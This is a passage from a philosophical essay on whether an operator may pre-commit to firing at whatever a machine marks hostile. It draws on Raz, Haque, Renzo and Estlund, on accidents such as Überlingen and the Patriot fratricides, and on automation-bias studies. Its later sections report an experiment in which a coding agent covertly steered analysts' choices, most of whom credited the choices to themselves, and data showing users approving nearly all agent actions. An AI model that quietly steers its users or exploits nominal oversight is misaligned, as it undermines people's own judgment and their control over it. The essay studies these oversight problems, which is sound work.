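In the first variation, she agrees again one second before each mark appears, instead of once at noon. She still knows nothing about the object and still promises to fire. MacIntosh's argument barely applies here, since there is hardly any earlier decision to stick to. But the objections all still apply, because she hasn't considered the passenger's case, verified a target or kept the freedom to show mercy. This suggests that the objections are not mainly about timing, although Lieblich presents his as being about timing.

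In another version of the case, the delay is restored but she knows what she will be firing at. At noon, the commander shows her pictures and routes of six uncrewed attack drones that will cross her sector that afternoon. She studies them, agrees that the battery should shoot down all six, and then fires whenever the system reports that it has found one. She acts hours after deciding and checks nothing at the time. Yet tracing now leads to people who understood these particular targets, and she has had the time and information that Asaro asks for. Even the comparison with a medical directive works, because she knows what she has decided, like the patient who refuses the ventilator. Lieblich could still object that something might change by two o'clock. For example, a drone might come down in a field, leaving no reason to attack it. But his objection is only as strong as the chance of such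 a change, which a short shift or a way of passing on news could reduce.

The last case keeps the original agreement, with its delay and unknown targets, but she sees a clear picture of every object before she fires and can refuse without penalty. This meets much of what Shany and Shereshevsky ask for, and it gives her a real chance of noticing a manifestly unlawful shot. But it does little to help her tell similar-looking aircraft apart.

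Deciding early matters mainly because it usually means deciding with less knowledge of the target and less chance to respond to what happens next. An operator who studies six drones and agrees at noon to shoot them down has more control over her shots at two o'clock than one who agrees, a second before firing, to shoot at a target she knows nothing about.

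## Can the agreement justify harm to people who never agreed to it?

The operator made her agreement with her commander. If the system marks an airliner as hostile and she fires at it, the passengers can object that they never agreed to it. Two people can't normally cancel what they owe to a third by making a deal with each other. If a man promises his brother that he will knock down a neighbour's fence, the neighbour still has a right to her fence.

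But many people think a soldier may kill under orders when a private person may not, even though the people he kills never accepted his army's authority. Perhaps a machine's instruction can work the same way once a commander has ordered people to follow it.

### Whose instruction is it?

Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, gives that name to automated systems that some people use to exercise power over others, by largely determining what they can know, have or choose. He also asks whether such a system could ever hold the power itself. If it only applies rules that somebody wrote, or if its designers or users effectively control it, he thinks it is a tool and the power belongs to them. But if it has learned its own way of working, and runs at a speed and scale beyond anyone's effective control, then perhaps the system itself exercises power. (In Lazar's view, this doesn't require it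 to be conscious or a moral agent.)

The commander has the power if he watches the results and can suspend the tracking system within a minute. More of the power seems to lie with the system if it marks hundreds of objects an hour by patterns that nobody wrote down, and every crew fires at all of them.

Having power over people is different from having a right to use it, though. Lazar asks what the power is for, how it is used, and who uses it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple decided how contact-tracing on their phones would weigh privacy against public health. Lazar argues that even if they weighed the two correctly, the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries. Similarly, an engineer might choose an excellent threshold for marking aircraft as hostile without having the right to choose it.

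In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect that in many future teams of humans and machines, an AI will direct human bodies. They call these teams "minotaurs", in contrast to the "centaurs" that military writers often describe, in which a human head directs a machine's body. They point out that AI is already better at choosing targets than robots are at crossing mud or loading guns, and that software in Amazon's warehouses tells people what to fetch and from where. They predict that soldiers will start by taking an AI's advice and that the advice will eventually have the force of orders, because anyone who overrules a better-informed machine puts lives at risk.

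Taken alone, the operator and the tracking system look like a minotaur, a team in which the machine directs the human. Sparrow and Henschke note that whether a team fits this description depends on where we draw its boundary. If we include the commander, who wrote the order and can withdraw it, a human is in charge again. So if the system's mark carries any authority, that authority probably comes from the commander, and ultimately from the state.

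Sparrow and Henschke also consider whether taking orders from a machine degrades soldiers, since a machine can't respect them as people or give them reasons for its orders. They reply that soldiers who enlist consent to being used for larger purposes, and that human superiors also have arbitrary power over them. This reply is reasonable for the operator, but it doesn't extend to the passengers, who didn't enlist.

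### Who benefits when she obeys?

Under Raz's normal justification thesis, a machine has legitimate authority over its operator if she would comply better with her reasons by obeying it. Meeting this condition shows at most that obedience serves the operator, but someone else dies when the machine makes a mistake.

This objection is easy to overstate. The operator's reasons, in Raz's sense, include sparing airliners and not just her own good, so passengers are usually safer when she complies with those reasons better. It would be odd for a passenger to demand that she rely on her own judgment if that made the passenger three times as likely to die.

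But passengers as a group can benefit while some of them lose. Suppose 1,000 harmless aircraft fly past, and 50 belong to a charter company whose aircraft the system tends to misidentify. The system wrongly marks 20 of the 1,000, including ten charter flights. The operator, judging for herself, would have wrongly marked 60, spread evenly, including three charter flights. If she defers to the system, the risk of a false mark rises from 6% to 20% for the charter company's passengers and falls from 6% to about 1% for everyone else. She complies better with her reasons overall, but it is hard to see why that should satisfy the charter passengers, whose risk has more than tripled.

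Even people whose risk fell never agreed to the arrangement. A surgeon may not operate on someone without asking, even if the operation would help him. So we need to know whether the operator's better compliance changes what she owes to the people she might hit.

### Haque's argument and its limits

The legal scholar Adil Haque used Raz's account to defend the laws of war in *Law and Morality at War* (2017). Parry and Viehoff, in *Instrumental Authority and Its Challenges*, reconstruct his argument roughly as follows:

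1. The laws of war have authority over soldiers if soldiers would act less wrongly by following them than by relying on their own moral judgment.
2. Soldiers are bad at judging which individuals have lost their right not to be attacked, partly because of fear, hatred and bias.
3. Soldiers fighting a just war therefore do less wrong by obeying a strict ban on targeting civilians than by deciding case by case.
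4. Soldiers fighting an unjust war have no legitimate targets, but killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers, so they also do less wrong by obeying.

Haque concludes that both sides have reason to obey the laws of war, and that acts those laws allow are permissible "in the instrumental sense". If this argument holds for the laws of war, it might hold for a tracking system, since the operator also does less wrong by following something more reliable than she is.

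Parry and Viehoff think the instrumental permission is much weaker than it sounds. They describe a lifeguard, Bella, who was too lazy to attend the training session about a hidden sandbank. Three people are drowning, and she could have saved them all if she had known where the sandbank was. Now the best she can do is follow the directions of Old Rick, an expert in a wheelchair, and save two. She should obey Rick, but she still had a duty to the third swimmer, is to blame for his death, and owes compensation for it.

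A passer-by called Ben might not know about the same sandbank, through no fault of his own. At first he has a duty to save only the third swimmer, who is near the beach, because reaching the other two would be too dangerous. Once Rick can guide him safely to those two, his duty changes, and he does nothing wrong in leaving the third. Parry and Viehoff call Rick's authority over Bella *remedial* because it makes up for a failing that never excused her from her duty.

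They think authority over soldiers who would otherwise kill the wrong people is usually remedial too. In their example, a private fights in an unjust war that he believes is just. He will kill fewer innocent soldiers if he follows his general's orders than if he picks targets himself. Given his bad judgment, he should let the orders guide him. But the people he kills still had a right not to be killed, and he can't answer their complaint by saying that he would have killed more people on his own.

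The operator's position is less clear, because Parry and Viehoff don't say exactly which failings belong in which group. Being unable to read a radar track as well as a computer seems more like Ben's ignorance than Bella's. But Ben only failed to rescue someone, whereas the operator kills. Ben's duty to attempt a rescue depends partly on how much it would demand of him, but the passengers' right to life doesn't seem to depend on how hard their airliner is to recognise. So it seems best to say that they keep this right and the operator violates it. Whether we should also blame her depends on whether her mistake was reasonable, which the instrumental permission doesn't settle.

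Parry and Viehoff also criticize Haque for comparing too few options. Dean, an ambulance driver, gets overexcited and endangers pedestrians. He would drive more safely if he obeyed a radio controller who sends him along quieter streets. He would drive even more safely if he listened to soothing music on headphones, but then he couldn't hear the controller. Haque's test implies that the controller's directions bind Dean, because obeying them is better than using his own judgment. Parry and Viehoff think he should put on the headphones, because an authority binds people only if obeying it beats every other strategy they could actually carry out, given their failings.

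The operator has such a strategy, which is to fire only when she and the system both classify an object as hostile. In the earlier example where a wrongful shot was ten times as bad as a missed one, this reduced the harm from 1,100 units to 454. So on Parry and Viehoff's test, the system's marks don't bind her in that example.

But the result depends on how well she judges tracks in the time she has. Suppose an attack leaves her five seconds per track, and she judges only 70% correctly. If she still fires only when she agrees with the system, the harm rises to 1,870 units, mostly from missiles she lets through, so she should follow the system. Relying on her own judgment does less harm only if she is right on more than about 83% of tracks. The same mark might therefore bind her during a fast attack but not when she has more time.

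So their criticism implies that a machine's instruction binds someone only if following it is better than any other method she could manage. Even then, the instruction would only guide how she decides, and she would still have the same duties to the people she harms. An advance agreement could meet the condition if its terms were good enough, but no agreement between the operator and her commander could remove those duties.

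The commander may still have been right to impose the agreement. Suppose Dean knows about the headphones but can't be bothered to put them on. Parry and Viehoff say that the controller may be justified in directing him, since he will otherwise drive worse, although her directions still don't bind him. A commander with tired crews who won't check anything carefully might likewise be right to order them to follow the system. An operator willing to do better could still have no duty to obey.

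### When the order is a mistake

Some philosophers think that an authority can make it right for a soldier to carry out a mistaken order to kill. The philosopher Jeff McMahan calls this "moral alchemy". He asks how people could gain a right to kill outsiders by setting up political relations among themselves.

Renzo (2018), in *Political Authority and Unjust Wars*, replies that people need states to live together peacefully and respect each other's rights, and that a state can make this possible only if its commands bind even when they are mistaken. He compares this to a case where a doctor, sincerely trying to save a patient, tells a nurse to give the patient a pill. The nurse has a duty to give it, even if it turns out to be lethal. Renzo thinks hospitals would work much less well if nurses treated such directions as mere advice.

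He adds that outsiders also benefit. Swedes are better off if Danes fight only when Denmark's government decides in good faith that a war is just, because the alternative is violence by groups that don't even try to meet that standard. This is a better argument than that the Danes agreed among themselves, but it relies on the arrangement being good for the Swedes. The passengers on the charter company's aircraft could reply that following the system isn't good for *them*.

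Renzo doesn't think the nurse should always obey. If she is justified in believing that the pill will kill the patient, and is confident enough of it, she should refuse. He therefore rejects Raz's claim that an order gives an exclusionary reason, which would keep the danger of the pill out of her decision altogether. For Renzo, an order gives a *presumptive reason*: she should leave the competing considerations aside unless she has strong enough grounds for thinking that the order is a serious mistake. After that, she may weigh everything, and the killing of innocent people will normally outweigh the duty to obey. (Armies set different limits on obedience. Grimal and Pollard contrast the American rule, which lets soldiers disobey only clearly unlawful orders, with the German one, which also requires that an order respect human dignity and serve an official purpose.)

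The operator could presume that a mark is correct unless she is justified in believing it is wrong. When half the tracks are hostile and she disagrees with a mark, there is a 24% chance that the mark is wrong. That chance is too low to justify the belief, so the presumption stands and she fires. If hostile tracks are rare, her disagreement is usually enough to rebut the presumption.

However, a 24% chance of destroying an airliner seems enough to make her hesitate, even if the mark is probably right. Estlund (2025) makes a similar criticism of Renzo's exception in *The Weight of Authority in War*. The exception depends on how well-founded and confident the soldier's belief is, so it seems to require a soldier who isn't confident enough to obey, even if obeying would contribute to the collapse of civilisation. Estlund thinks that sufficiently terrible consequences must by themselves lift the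 duty to obey, though he doubts that the death of an innocent person is obviously terrible enough.

Renzo does think that how carefully people should check an authority's decisions depends on how likely and how grave its mistakes are. A quick glance is enough for a pointless traffic light, but when an authority is prone to error and its errors would cause serious injustice, he thinks people have a duty to scrutinise its decisions actively. A soldier can think for weeks about the single decision to go to war, whereas the operator may receive dozens of marks in an afternoon. She could do some of this scrutiny at noon by reading the trial report. But if she promised to look for no mistakes after that, she would be promising to neglect a duty that Renzo thinks she has.

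In *Authority and Harm in War*, Parry (2014) goes further in defence of obedience. He argues from a service-based account like Raz's that morality can require people, all things considered, to obey commands to cause serious harm that would plainly be unjustified without the command. If he is right, the victim's lack of agreement doesn't automatically defeat the operator's reason to fire. But whether his argument covers the operator depends on whether a tracking system can provide the kind of service that grounds a command. That is harder to show by the standard in his later article with Viehoff, where they ask whether the operator had a better strategy available.

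Estlund tries to show that opponents of obedience also have to accept something implausible. In Estlund's example, a country called Crushia invades Nukraine with at least a million soldiers, most of whom had no reasonable choice but to fight. They kill or severely injure about 450,000 people, fewer than one victim for every two soldiers, and at most moments any given soldier threatens nobody. Hardly anyone would die if Nukraine gave up. If killing someone can be justified only because it prevents death or injury, or because that person is guilty of causing them, then Nukraine may attack almost none of these soldiers and must in effect surrender.

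Many people would reject that conclusion. They might say that Nukraine's soldiers may kill to defend their country's independence when they act under a proper chain of command, but a lone vigilante may not. If so, following orders can make killing permissible when it otherwise wouldn't be. But Nukraine's orders are not mistaken, and Estlund doesn't claim to have proved that following a mistaken order can do the same. He thinks only that neither side has shown the other to be wrong.

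### Can a machine's output replace a procedure?

Estlund mainly compares the soldier to a jailer who believes, with good reason, that his prisoner is innocent. If her trial was fair, many people think the jailer shouldn't free her, because guilt is for the court to decide. They might think this even if all his evidence, including her conviction, suggests that she is innocent. A soldier might similarly have to respect his society's good-faith decision to fight.

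Estlund limits his defence of obedience to orders that meet five conditions:

1. The authority has done everything people can expect of it to avoid fighting unjustly, so any mistake is an honest one.
2. It has considered whatever relevant evidence the soldier has.
3. The soldier believes, and the authority justifiably believes, that the enemy soldier is in the wrong and part of a great threat.
4. Everyone knows that only killing will remove the supposed threat.
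5. The killing would be permissible if the authority's beliefs about the enemy were true.

The commander's order at noon could meet the first condition, because he may have read the trials carefully, excluded the busiest air routes and honestly tried to protect civilians. But his order can't meet the second or third condition for an object that hadn't yet appeared, because he had no evidence or beliefs about it. The mark at two o'clock concerns the right object, but it leaves out evidence such as the airport's call about a lost airliner. It also doesn't show that a radio warning would fail, so it can't meet the fourth condition by itself.

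Engineers could fix some of this by connecting the system to the airport's telephone line and programming it to recommend a warning first. Even then, its output would lack the authority of a court's decision, which is what makes the jailer's case persuasive. Suppose there had been no trial, and the jailer had only a printout from a program that identifies criminals correctly 98% of the time. He would have strong evidence that the prisoner is guilty. But if he then learned something that made her innocence more likely than not, he would have no reason to keep her locked up, because releasing her wouldn't take the decision away from a court. The program's output matters only as evidence, so it can't justify holding her once better evidence points the other way.

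Someone might reply that people with authority can choose to make a machine's output final. A tennis tournament can decide that an electronic line-caller's calls are final, and an umpire who disagrees with one shouldn't overrule it. Similarly, Parliament could adopt a tracking system after long debate and good trials, and an operator who followed the system would then be deferring to Parliament.

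This is probably the best case for treating a mark as authoritative, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that the passengers, unlike the tournament players, never agreed to any rules. (Estlund's wartime procedure doesn't consult the enemy either, so this alone wouldn't persuade him.) The second is that adopting a method is different from deciding a case. Suppose a court passes sentence at noon on "everyone whom the software names this afternoon". A jailer who receives a name at two o'clock can't say that the court considered this person and found her guilty. The operator is in much the same position, because her commander never considered *this* aircraft.

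The second weakness matters less when no person is the target. If a system correctly identifies a target as an uncrewed missile, there is nobody on board with a right to have somebody consider their case. A good method, used honestly, may then be all the justification the commander needs. But if the system is wrong, there may be people on board, and they had that right regardless of what the screen showed.

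### Who answers for a wrong instruction?

Robert Sparrow argued in an earlier paper that if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, nobody, whether engineer, commander or machine, could justly be blamed. Schieman disagrees in *The Soldier's Share*. He treats such a weapon as a sophisticated tool and holds the people who delegate tasks to it responsible, because they ought to recognise its limits.

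Schieman supports this with the case of Steven Green, an American soldier who, with others, attacked and murdered a family in Iraq. Green had told a combat-stress team that he wanted to kill Iraqis, but he remained on duty. Schieman blames Green's superiors for leaving him there, and he thinks a commander is responsible for her competence as well as for what she knew and intended. He also thinks the superiors' blame is more or less independent of Green's, so blaming them doesn't make Green less guilty.

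If blame works this way, the operator, the commander and the developer don't have to divide a fixed amount of it. Suppose the operator shoots down an airliner because the system marked it as hostile. Each person's blame depends on what they did and what they could have known.

The operator is responsible for firing if she had a clear sign that the mark was wrong, such as the call from the airport. Even Estlund's defence of obedience wouldn't protect her, because he suggests that a soldier may disobey when the authority overlooked something that would have left it with no excuse for its decision. If she had no such sign, we should ask whether she had good grounds for accepting the agreement and whether she could have refused it.

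The commander is responsible for imposing the agreement and for its terms. If he read a report that the system does badly in heavy rain and still ordered the crew to follow it in all weather, he is at fault even if the operator did everything right. Not understanding the report is no defence, since understanding it was part of his job. He is also responsible for telling the operator to ignore signs that she would otherwise have noticed.

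The developer is responsible for what he told the buyer, what he left out, and choices such as the threshold for marking an aircraft. His mistakes can also affect many more people than an operator's. Lazar similarly points out that the maker of COMPAS, a program American courts use to predict reoffending, affects thousands of cases when it chooses between definitions of fairness. If 40 batteries use the tracking system and the developer hides a fault, passengers near all 40 are in danger, even if every operator and commander acts reasonably. But if the developer reported the fault clearly and the commander ignored the warning, the commander deserves most of the blame for using the system.

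When nobody could have known, Sparrow and Henschke suspect that the law will assign responsibility to a human further up the chain of command. This might ensure that someone is held to account, but it could punish a commander who took every reasonable precaution. Renzo thinks a soldier can be justified in obeying and still wrong the people he kills, so he may have duties to apologise and pay compensation even if nobody was careless. Estlund finds the idea of a permissible wrong paradoxical and says that the wrong in such cases isn't the soldier's. They disagree about whether the operator wronged the passengers, but on either view it seems reasonable that the state, which chose the system and benefited from it, should compensate the passengers' families.

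The operator did her thinking when she accepted the agreement, so she can deserve blame for accepting it. Once Bella reaches the beach, she does the best she can, but we blame her for the third swimmer's death because she skipped her training. Similarly, an operator who accepted the agreement after reading only a sales brochure may have had no chance to recognise the airliner at two o'clock and still be to blame for shooting it down.

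Blame for the agreement doesn't replace blame for what happens later, though. At two o'clock Bella can't undo her mistake, but the operator can still hold fire. If she agreed based on a brochure and then ignored the airport's call, she did two things wrong, and having agreed in advance excuses neither.

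## Do people do better when they check the machine or when they follow it?

An operator who knows that she is right on 94% of tracks and the system on 98% can work out whether to follow it. Real operators seldom have such figures. They have accident reports, a few experiments, and their own impression of how well things have gone so far, and these don't all support the same conclusion.

### Obeying the collision-avoidance system

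Airline pilots already do something close to committing in advance to follow a machine. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which picks up signals from nearby aircraft. It first warns the crew of traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a *resolution advisory*, a spoken instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

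On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height over southern Germany. According to the German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), at 21:34:56 the 757's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) instructed its crew to descend, and about two seconds later they switched off the autopilot and started down. But a controller in Zurich had just told the Tupolev's crew to descend as well, and according to the aviation journalist David Learmount, they began to obey him within seven seconds. While they were descending, their own TCAS instructed them to climb.

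One of the Tupolev's crew pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction, which may have settled the disagreement, and they kept descending even when TCAS instructed them to climb faster. The 757's crew told Zurich control about their own descent only 13 seconds before the collision. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet near the town of Überlingen, 36 seconds after the 757's crew first heard "descend". The collision killed 60 passengers and nine crew on the Tupolev and two pilots on the 757, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

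BFU lists the Tupolev crew's descent among the immediate causes of the collision, along with the controller's failure to notice the conflict in time. As underlying causes, it found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Swiss air traffic company had for years let one controller work alone at night while the other rested. James Albright, a pilot, considers it unfair to blame the Russian crew. American rules already put TCAS above the controller, but Albright (2012) explains in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) didn't address the question. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* instead describes ICAO's rules as ambiguous. On both accounts, the crew had two instructions and no clear rule for choosing between them, so the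 collision doesn't by itself show that they should have trusted the machine.

If the 757 had stayed level, the controller's instruction might have taken the Tupolev safely beneath it. The instruction was disastrous because the 757's crew were obeying a TCAS advisory to descend. Raz's account gives most support to obedience in cases like this, because the advisories come in pairs, and a crew that substitutes its own plan, however sensible, can make the other crew's manoeuvre unsafe. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators' view that the design of TCAS allows "only one procedure" after a resolution advisory, which is to follow it. That holds even if the crew must depart from a controller's instructions or the ordinary right of way.

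In January 2001, before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people nearly collided in almost the same way after a trainee controller's mistake, as Albright recounts. ICAO changed its procedures only in 2003, after Überlingen. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The one exception is that they need not follow an advisory if doing so would endanger the aircraft, for instance by stalling it. The exception doesn't cover a pilot who thinks the controller has a better view of the traffic, and a pilot who can't safely follow an advisory to climb still may not descend.

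People don't always follow a clear rule. In June 2011, a Germanwings Airbus and another aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern. According to a summary that Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on a pilots' forum, Swiss investigators explained that a controller's clearance had put the aircraft on converging paths, and that one crew followed its TCAS advisories at first but then went back to following the controller. Switzerland's Büro für Flugunfalluntersuchungen also investigated an encounter that went better. In its *Schlussbericht BER1315/HLX3680*, one crew reports climbing on an advisory and the other reports a "TCAS descent".

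A handful of incidents can't establish how often following TCAS works better than second-guessing it. But they suggest that the worst arrangement is for some people to follow the machine while others don't, or for one person to change her mind halfway.

### Trusting the Patriot

The operator's job looks more like a Patriot crew's than an airline pilot's. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

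The British board of inquiry into the first shooting found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly wasn't working, and the crew on the ground had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

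In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's overall performance. It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That would have made sense under a heavy missile attack. But Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, with good results, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Board noted that the batteries could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very improbable failure was likely to happen somewhere. If the system misclassified one in a million of three million observations, we should expect three friendly aircraft to appear as threats.

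The Patriot could be extremely accurate and still be a bad system to trust blindly in that war, because hostile tracks were rare. The army was using a policy suited to a different mix of targets.

The Board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Telling crews to be more careful would have done much less, because a crew with a minute to decide, a friendly aircraft that doesn't identify itself, and a screen that shows a missile has hardly anything to check the classification against. The Board also observed that the identification equipment had performed poorly in many earlier exercises. People knew about the weakness, but nobody had reliably fixed it or set a firm limit on when crews should trust the system.

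### Twenty seconds for each target

The most disputed recent example comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* on a system called Lavender, which he said scored people by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. His account rests mainly on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and been involved in using AI to select targets. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the early weeks. According to the report, the army approved general use of the system's lists after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found it about 90% accurate. Some officers said that from then on they spent around 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, often only to confirm that the target was male.

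The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the army's own orders. Outsiders can't compare the officers' testimony with the army's records, so the dispute remains open.

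If the officers' account is correct, reviewing all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would have taken about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks' work for one person. If 10% of the names were wrong, 3,700 people shouldn't have been on the list. The check would have removed the women, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had taken over a militant's old phone, mistakes the officers also described.

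This resembles the operator's arrangement in that someone tested the system, thought the result good enough, and told people to rely on it. But the test couldn't show that following the system was better than the alternatives, let alone that an error rate of one in ten was tolerable when the errors were deaths. The 90% figure measured only how often the marks were right. There is no sign that anybody compared it with the analysts' own accuracy, and it didn't include how many bystanders a strike would kill. The 20 seconds seem to have added little besides formal human approval.

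### What experiments found

Accidents and leaks come to light because something went wrong. Experiments can also record how well people do when the machine works, and compare people with and without an aid.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the best-known early experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They gave 80 students a simulated flying task in which they had to watch gauges and respond to certain events. Half had a computer to monitor the gauges and recommend actions. The experimenters told this group that the gauges were always right and the computer was very reliable but not perfect. When the computer failed to announce an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When it recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

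These students had good reason to check the computer, because they could see the gauges and knew which source to believe. The figures cover only the events on which the computer failed, so we can't tell from them whether it helped over the whole task. The participants were also students, not pilots. The experiment shows that a person who is supposed to check a machine may not do so, which undermines any defence of human oversight that relies only on a person being present.

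Experience doesn't reliably solve the problem. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professional mammogram readers interpreted cases with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool. Presumably they were better than the computer on those cases, and were less inclined to look when it flagged nothing.

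In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. It pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured how well people and an AI did separately and together. On average, people working with AI did about 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

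For the operator, the average matters less than how the results varied with whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people did better, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI did better. We should expect this if people can't tell when they are right to disagree with the machine, as the operator couldn't in the disagreement calculation. She is worse than her system on average, so the meta-analysis suggests that she would lose accuracy by deciding case by case whether to accept its marks.

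That is a point in favour of her agreement. It applies less directly to a trained crew with a second radar than to the people in most of these experiments, who often had no special training and no information that the AI lacked. The AI systems in the experiments are also old by now. Better AI won't necessarily change the pattern, but it should increase the number of tasks where the machine alone beats the person, and where a human check is therefore more likely to reduce accuracy.

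*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) collects results that cast doubt on whether explanations help people check a machine. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kim and colleagues found much the same with language models in 2025, but people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source they could look up or an inconsistency they could notice. An operator would probably gain little from a sentence about why the system classified an object as hostile, and more from seeing the second radar's reading beside the mark.

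*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which participants could answer factual questions or decline to answer. Overall, AI advice made them less willing to withhold judgment, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. In one experiment, the advice appeared automatically next to every question, much as a mark appears on the operator's screen, and the experimenters varied whether anything was at stake.

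This is a worry for anyone who wants the operator to fire only when she and the system agree. The calculation in favour of that rule depended on her judgment being independent of the mark. If seeing "hostile" turns her "I can't tell" into "yes, probably hostile", she will agree with the system much more often than calculated, and many of the wrongful shots the rule should prevent will go ahead. One could show her the track before the mark, though in a fast attack there may be no time.

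### The analysts who followed their agents

In all these cases, people had a machine's verdict on a question with a right answer. A trial that researchers at the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026 looked at choices with no right answer, and people chose the option their AI agent favoured 86% of the time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report on how AI companies delegate research to their own systems, cites this headline result as a warning that formal human authorisation may not mean a human decision.

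In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin summarise their trial, in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The analysts had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether a farm advice programme was working and whether to expand it. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* lists four decisions they had to make: how to measure productivity, how to compare farms, which farms the estimate should cover, and how to weight the data.

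Each decision had two reasonable options, and the researchers randomly assigned the agent to favour one without telling the analysts. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that the agent had to argue for its option without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the evidence went against it. Without the agent's influence, analysts should have matched its option about half the time. They matched it in 92% of the choices of productivity measure, 90% for weighting, 82% for the method of comparison and 81% for coverage.

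One way to estimate the size of this effect is to assume that some choices followed the agent and the rest were unrelated to it. The unrelated choices would still match the agent's half the time by chance, so a match rate of 86% would mean that about 72% of the choices followed the agent (72% plus half of the remaining 28%).

Mediafax reports that analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued its case switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one of their answers, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% credited the agent. Of those who filled in the final questionnaire, 52% thought the recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as it influenced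 those who said it had taken the lead.

None of this shows that the analysts did badly. Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake in the way that firing at an airliner is. The researchers deliberately made the agents take sides, and ordinary agents may influence analysts less. They also tested only one task, according to UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases*. The agent's influence was much weaker on the final recommendation, where 54% of analysts supported expanding the programme when the agent favoured it and 36% when it didn't. By then the analysts had numerical results and a threshold for what counted as a worthwhile improvement, although their earlier choices may have affected those results.

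The 50 analysts who used the agent did better in some respects than the 11 who worked without it. Their median time was 65 minutes, compared with 90, and three of the 50 made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11. The comparison isn't fair, because the 11 were less experienced on average and had chosen to work without the agent. Still, the same agent can make an analysis sounder while quietly making the judgment calls in it.

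These analysts had not agreed in advance to follow the agent. They had over an hour, the relevant expertise and full authority to decide, yet most of their choices still went the way the agent argued. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) draws a similar lesson from earlier research, in which automation bias persisted even though a person kept formal authority. An operator who agrees in advance to follow the system is better placed in one respect, because she knows she is following it. If the results are bad, she knows to revisit her decision to defer. An analyst who believes the agent's argument was his own doesn't know that he deferred, so he can't start there.

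The trial is also relevant to decisions on which two reasonable commanders could disagree, where the system's accuracy is no reason for the operator to defer to it. The analysts deferred mainly on these decisions, and less on the question where a number constrained them.

### Approving whatever the agent does

People who write software with AI agents regularly face a small version of the operator's choice. By default, a coding agent such as Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can approve each action or let the agent continue without asking.

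In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* that new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. A month later, in a post about a mode in which a second model vets the agent's actions, Anthropic said that users approved 93% of the requests for approval they saw.

The second figure is hard to interpret alone. If 93% of the requests were harmless, an attentive user would also have approved 93%. To know whether people were checking, we would need to know how many of the harmful requests they refused. Lumbroso points out that several agents ask a user to approve a command when the user has no realistic way to assess its consequences in the time available, even after reading it.

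In the February study, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped checking every step and started watching for trouble, which is roughly how a supervisor with a veto works. In another study by Anthropic, people mostly decided what to build and the agent decided how, and users who knew the subject recovered from errors more easily. These users may be protected less by inspecting each action than by being able to recognise a bad result and undo it.

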